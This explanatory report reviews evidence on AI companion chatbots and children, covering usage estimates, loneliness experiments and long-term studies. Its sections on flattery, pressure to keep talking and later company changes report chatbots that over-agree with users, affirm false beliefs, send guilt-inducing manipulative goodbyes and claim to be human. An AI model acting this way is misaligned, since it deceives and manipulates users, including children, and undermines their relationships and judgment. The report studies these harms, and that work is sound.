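The lower end of the UK estimate seems too high for the method the researchers describe. Sites for romantic or sexual companionship had 5.2 million UK visits a month, 44% of visits to platforms other than general-purpose chatbots, so these dedicated platforms had about 12 million visits altogether. Subtracting those from the published totals leaves roughly 34 million and 79 million companion-like visits to general-purpose chatbots. These are 17.3% and 39.8% of the same traffic, about 200 million visits. The researchers therefore appear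 to have used 17.3% for the lower estimate, not 3.4%, which would have given under 19 million.

The 12 million visits to dedicated platforms are the firmer part of the estimate, but one person can account for several visits. Worldwide, each visitor to a romantic or sexual companion site made about three visits a month on average. If that also held in the UK, 5.2 million visits to these sites would mean about 1.7 million visitors. The number of people would be lower, since some would use more than one site. On mixed-use platforms, which combine purposes such as friendship and romance, the average was 16 visits a month.

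The researchers had little data on mobile apps, so they will have missed much of the use on phones. Their figures are also nearly two years old. UK visits to the larger mixed-use platforms were growing by about 25% a month in early 2025. That rate couldn't have lasted long, but it could easily have made the totals out of date by that summer.

### Where Ofcom's 9% fits

A survey that asks what chatbots are used for is the right way to find out how many children have sought company from one, and the result is clearest as a share of all children. Conversation records are better for measuring how much of a chatbot's use is personal, and web traffic is better for tracking demand for companion products. To find out how many children are attached to a chatbot, researchers would need to combine questions about how often children use it with statements like Vodafone's about what it means to them.

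Ofcom's results are towards the low end of surveys that asked young people in the UK whether they used AI for company or friendship, at about 7% of online children in November and 6% of all children in May. Nominet found 12% for friendship or companionship, and OnSide found 12% for company.

OnSide surveyed 11- to 18-year-olds, so its higher figure may partly reflect their age. Nominet covered the same ages as Ofcom, and the gap between its 12% and Ofcom's 7% is too large to be due to chance alone. Some children who chose "friendship" in Nominet's survey might not have chosen "company" in Ofcom's, or Nominet's sample may have included keener users. The comparable UK surveys put the share between one child in 16 and one in eight.

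## What companionship use does to people

Adults who talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes tend to feel slightly less lonely straight afterwards, but daily chats over several weeks have not made people less lonely overall. Adults who keep using a companion app heavily have slightly lower well-being, though the app may not be the cause. Researchers have done very little comparable work with children.

Ofcom's November surveys measured how people use chatbots, not how that use affects them. The 9% of child users who sought company from a chatbot could be better off for it, worse off or much the same.

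### Harm without a harmful message

Ofcom's discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy*, covers risks beyond individual harmful messages. As Children of the Digital Age explains it, the problem may lie in how a conversation develops over time. The group imagines a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. Every reply might be acceptable, but the child could come to rely on the chatbot instead of talking to their friends. Nobody yet knows how often this happens.

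A filter that checks messages one at a time would miss this kind of harm. The group therefore wants companies to test long conversations too, and to check whether a chatbot detects repeated requests for reassurance and directs the child to other people.

*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that some weaknesses develop through continuing interaction, so nobody can fully identify them in advance. It calls these "emergent vulnerabilities". For example, a cheerful boy with plenty of friends would not be on a school's list of vulnerable pupils in September, but he could be quite dependent on a chatbot by Easter.

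The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found some evidence in 2026 that chatbots' replies get worse as conversations go on. *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), from Children of the Digital Age, describes the tests. Researchers held 180 conversations with ten systems, three of them AI companions. They assessed whether each of 1,800 replies about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants challenged a hateful belief, reinforced it or made it more extreme.

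About one in 30 replies from the mainstream chatbots was high-risk. Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones, and harmful replies became more likely as conversations got longer. The harmful replies tended to reinforce conspiracy theories rather than encourage violence.

One in 30 sounds low, but it adds up over a conversation. If each reply carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one high-risk reply in ten would be:

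1 − (29/30)¹⁰ = 0.29, or 29%

The real share of conversations affected is probably lower, because bad replies are likely to cluster in the same conversations. The researchers also raised hateful subjects on purpose, so a girl chatting about her day would face much less risk. Their conversations had at most ten prompts, far fewer than in a friendship with a chatbot that lasts for months.

### Short-term relief from loneliness

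Some people argue that AI companions offer cheap emotional support at any hour to those who might otherwise have none. Muldoon and Mullally accept that this may ease loneliness, but warn of dependency and a distorted view of relationships. Some also argue that a chatbot lets a shy person practise talking, and about a quarter of the teenagers in the Bangor University survey thought companions were helping them make friends.

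The best evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from experiments with American adults in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one, the researchers randomly assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot built to act as a companion, talking to another participant, watching YouTube, or sitting alone doing nothing. A fifth group talked to the chatbot after being told it was a person, and the researchers analysed only those in this group who believed it. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

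| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talked to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talked to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watched YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness by about seven points, as did talking to a person. The chatbot's effect was about 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), which is usually considered small. The participants had expected to feel lonelier after the chat than they did.

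The "person" was a stranger who was also being paid to take part, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. It isn't clear that the chatbot did much better than YouTube either. Chance could explain the three-point fall among the YouTube viewers, but with only 37 of them, the experiment could easily have missed a small real effect.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran a week-long experiment in April 2024 with a better chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Participants were about 40 years old on average. The 314 people who completed the experiment in the chatbot group talked to it for 15 minutes a day, while the 362 in the comparison group only answered questions about their loneliness.

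Each chat reduced loneliness by about six points on average, from 36.6 to 30.7. After chatting, people were also less lonely than the comparison group, and the difference was clear on four of the seven days. This relief recurred each day but didn't build up over the week. Loneliness fell over that time in both groups, at least as fast among those who never used the chatbot.

The comparison group's task took less than two minutes, so the experiment can't rule out that spending 15 minutes on another pleasant activity, such as phoning a sister, would work as well as a chatbot or better.

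In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues compared the companion with a chatbot that showed no empathy and one that could only do basic tasks. Feeling heard explained more of the fall in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did. This fits the accounts of teenagers who value a chatbot because it doesn't criticise them.

### What happens over weeks and months

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games. Overall, the chats made no difference to people's loneliness or relationships. Those who most wanted to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and people who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their dealings with other people.

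Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. That counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, although people assigned to a chatbot may differ from those who seek one out. The student experiment that Fortune described also found no reduction in loneliness from texting a chatbot daily.

*How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of extended chatbot use* (2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

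The trial's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to use it beyond a daily minimum, so the time they spent was not randomised. Some may have talked to ChatGPT for longer because they were feeling lonely. And since everybody in the trial used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

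In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adults in the United States, with an average age of 30, who had chosen to use the companion app Character.AI. They surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who talked to the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be doing so a year later. People who kept up intensive use, companionship use or personal disclosure had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person.

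The link was very small. A person who used the chatbots more intensively by one standard deviation spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through lost company:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations of well-being

Even including the rest of the link, which could be due to chance, the total difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for most people to notice. This is an average, so it could hide a few people whom the app harms badly and others whom it helps.

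The order of events is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether the heavy users had seen less of their friends all along. An outside cause, such as a close friend moving abroad, could also explain the link. And 63% of the original sample didn't take the second survey, mostly because they had left the website the researchers recruited them from. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but that can't fully make up for the missing responses.

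The study gives some support to Carrigan's idea that people drift into companionship. Among the 331 who returned and still used chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Heavy users at the start also used chatbots more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers allowed for how they had used them at first. But all these people had already chosen an app full of invented characters, so they differ from people who start by asking ChatGPT about maths homework.

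Zhang also led an August 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It found that the people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to, according to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026). *Social Junk Food* interprets this as a sign that confiding in a chatbot works "in the wrong direction". That may be right, but people also confide more when their lives are going badly, and those with no friends nearby have fewer alternatives to a chatbot.

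Teenagers give mixed accounts of whether AI companions replace human contact. Samaritans cites a 2025 Common Sense Media report in which a third of American teenagers who used AI companions had chosen to discuss something important with one instead of a person. But few of the teenagers in the Bangor University survey thought companions were replacing their friendships. These findings are compatible, since a teenager can discuss a serious matter with a chatbot and still keep their friends.

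### Flattery

In *Artificial Intimacy*, Ofcom identifies excessive agreement by chatbots as one of its concerns. *What Happens When AI Always Tells Children They Are Right?* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) describes three pieces of research on excessive agreement, none of which was specifically about AI companions for children.

In a study that *Science* published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, those who talked to an overly agreeable AI became surer that they were right in a disagreement and less willing to repair it. They also trusted and preferred the AI that agreed with them, which gives companies an incentive to build models that agree too much.

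The second study suggests that the relief people get from chatbots may be hard to separate from flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to be warmer and reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that the warmer versions were about 40% more likely to agree with false beliefs and that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the relief came largely from feeling heard. A company that makes its chatbot more comforting could therefore also make it worse at telling a boy that he owes his brother an apology.

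The third used five studies with 3,075 participants to look at what happens over time. During a three-week experiment with an overly agreeable AI, people became less satisfied with their dealings with other people. By the end, they were almost as likely to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends or family. This is the best experimental evidence that a chatbot can draw people away from each other, but the chatbot was unusually agreeable, so the finding may not apply to every product.

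### Pressure to keep talking

Some companion apps try to stop people from leaving. In the Harvard Business School working paper that Ofcom highlights, De Freitas and other researchers said goodbye to six apps and examined the replies. Children of the Digital Age reports that, across the five general companion apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, such as those that made the user feel guilty or hinted at a secret.

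The share of manipulative goodbyes was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a well-being app, had none, so a company can evidently build a companion without them. Talkie is the app that 10-year-old Billy's school friends had started using. These results are from 2025, and the apps may have changed since.

The researchers also tested such replies on 3,458 American adults. A manipulative goodbye led people to send up to 16 times as many further messages as an ordinary one, though most of the effects were smaller. Some of those who wrote back may have been annoyed. People presumably send very few messages after an ordinary goodbye, so even a large multiple may mean only a short delay. Still, a child who goes to bed ten minutes later every night loses over an hour of sleep a week.

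De Freitas has since proposed an explanation called "caregiving system capture", in which people become attached to a companion chatbot partly because they feel it needs them. If this is right, a message about how lonely the chatbot will be could sway a kind child more than a selfish one.

### Why the results differ

The studies that found chatbots relieved loneliness mostly measured it minutes after a conversation, while those that found no change, or more loneliness, measured it after weeks or months. Both results can be right, because people can feel better after each chat without anything else in their lives changing.

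Random assignment matters at least as much. When researchers decide who talks to a chatbot, the groups should be alike in other ways, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. When people decide for themselves, the heaviest users may have been unhappier from the start. De Freitas and colleagues found a hint of this in records from Cleverbot, an old chatbot app. Conversations in which the user mentioned being lonely lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the rest. Loneliness may therefore lead to heavy use, though the reverse could also be true.

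But random assignment mostly tests people who wouldn't have sought out a companion. Someone paid to chat for 15 minutes a day is unlikely to fall in love with the chatbot or stay up until 3am talking to it. If serious harm affects one user in 100, a trial of 183 people would include about two of them, too few to change the average much. The trials are good evidence that ordinary use has little effect on most adults, but they could easily miss the rare cases that worry parents most.

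The products differ too. De Freitas and colleagues used their own friendly chatbot, which had no paid subscription, and the MIT trial used ChatGPT, so it is hard to apply either result to an app built to pressure people into staying. A chatbot designed to flatter had worse effects over three weeks than the ordinary companion in the 21-day trial. This suggests that design matters, although the two experiments also measured different things.

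### How much carries over to children

The people in the loneliness experiments and the year-long study were mostly in their twenties, thirties and forties. An eight-year-old could react more or less strongly than they did. Young children may be more likely to believe that a character is sad when they leave, which would make a chatbot's attempt to guilt them into staying more effective. But they also have parents who can take the tablet away, and they see other children at school every weekday.

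An experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden involved young children, though it was about advice, not company. Astor, Gredebäck and colleagues had six- and eight-year-olds choose, for each of 21 questions, whether to phone a parent in a nearby room or ask ChatGPT, which spoke through an iPad. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) reports that the children chose ChatGPT more often than their parent for questions about what another person was thinking or feeling.

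That is striking, because one might expect children to think a parent knows more about people than a computer does. But a talking iPad is more exciting than a phone call to Mum, and the children may have assumed they could ask her later. The experiment shows that young children are willing to consult a chatbot about other people, but it can't show that doing so for years would make them understand people less well.

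A trial that assigned lonely children to a companion app would be hard to justify, because some of these apps try to keep users from leaving. Following children over time would be easier to justify, and researchers would learn more about eight-year-olds from even a year of such data than from another experiment on adults.

### What companies have changed

Character.AI made the most drastic change, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. The same month, American senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would block minors from using AI companions and restrict emotionally manipulative design, as AIBM notes.

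Staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI attended a workshop that Anthropic helped to organise at Stanford University in November 2025. The workshop led Linthicum and six co-authors to report on the evidence and on responsible design in *AI Companions* (2026).

A ban works only if the company can tell who is under 18, and it doesn't change how the characters treat adults. Phillips quotes exchanges from November 2026, a year after the deadline, in which characters on the app still claimed to be human. The ban also doesn't cover children who use other chatbots for company, such as Harry, who talks to ChatGPT when his friends are busy.
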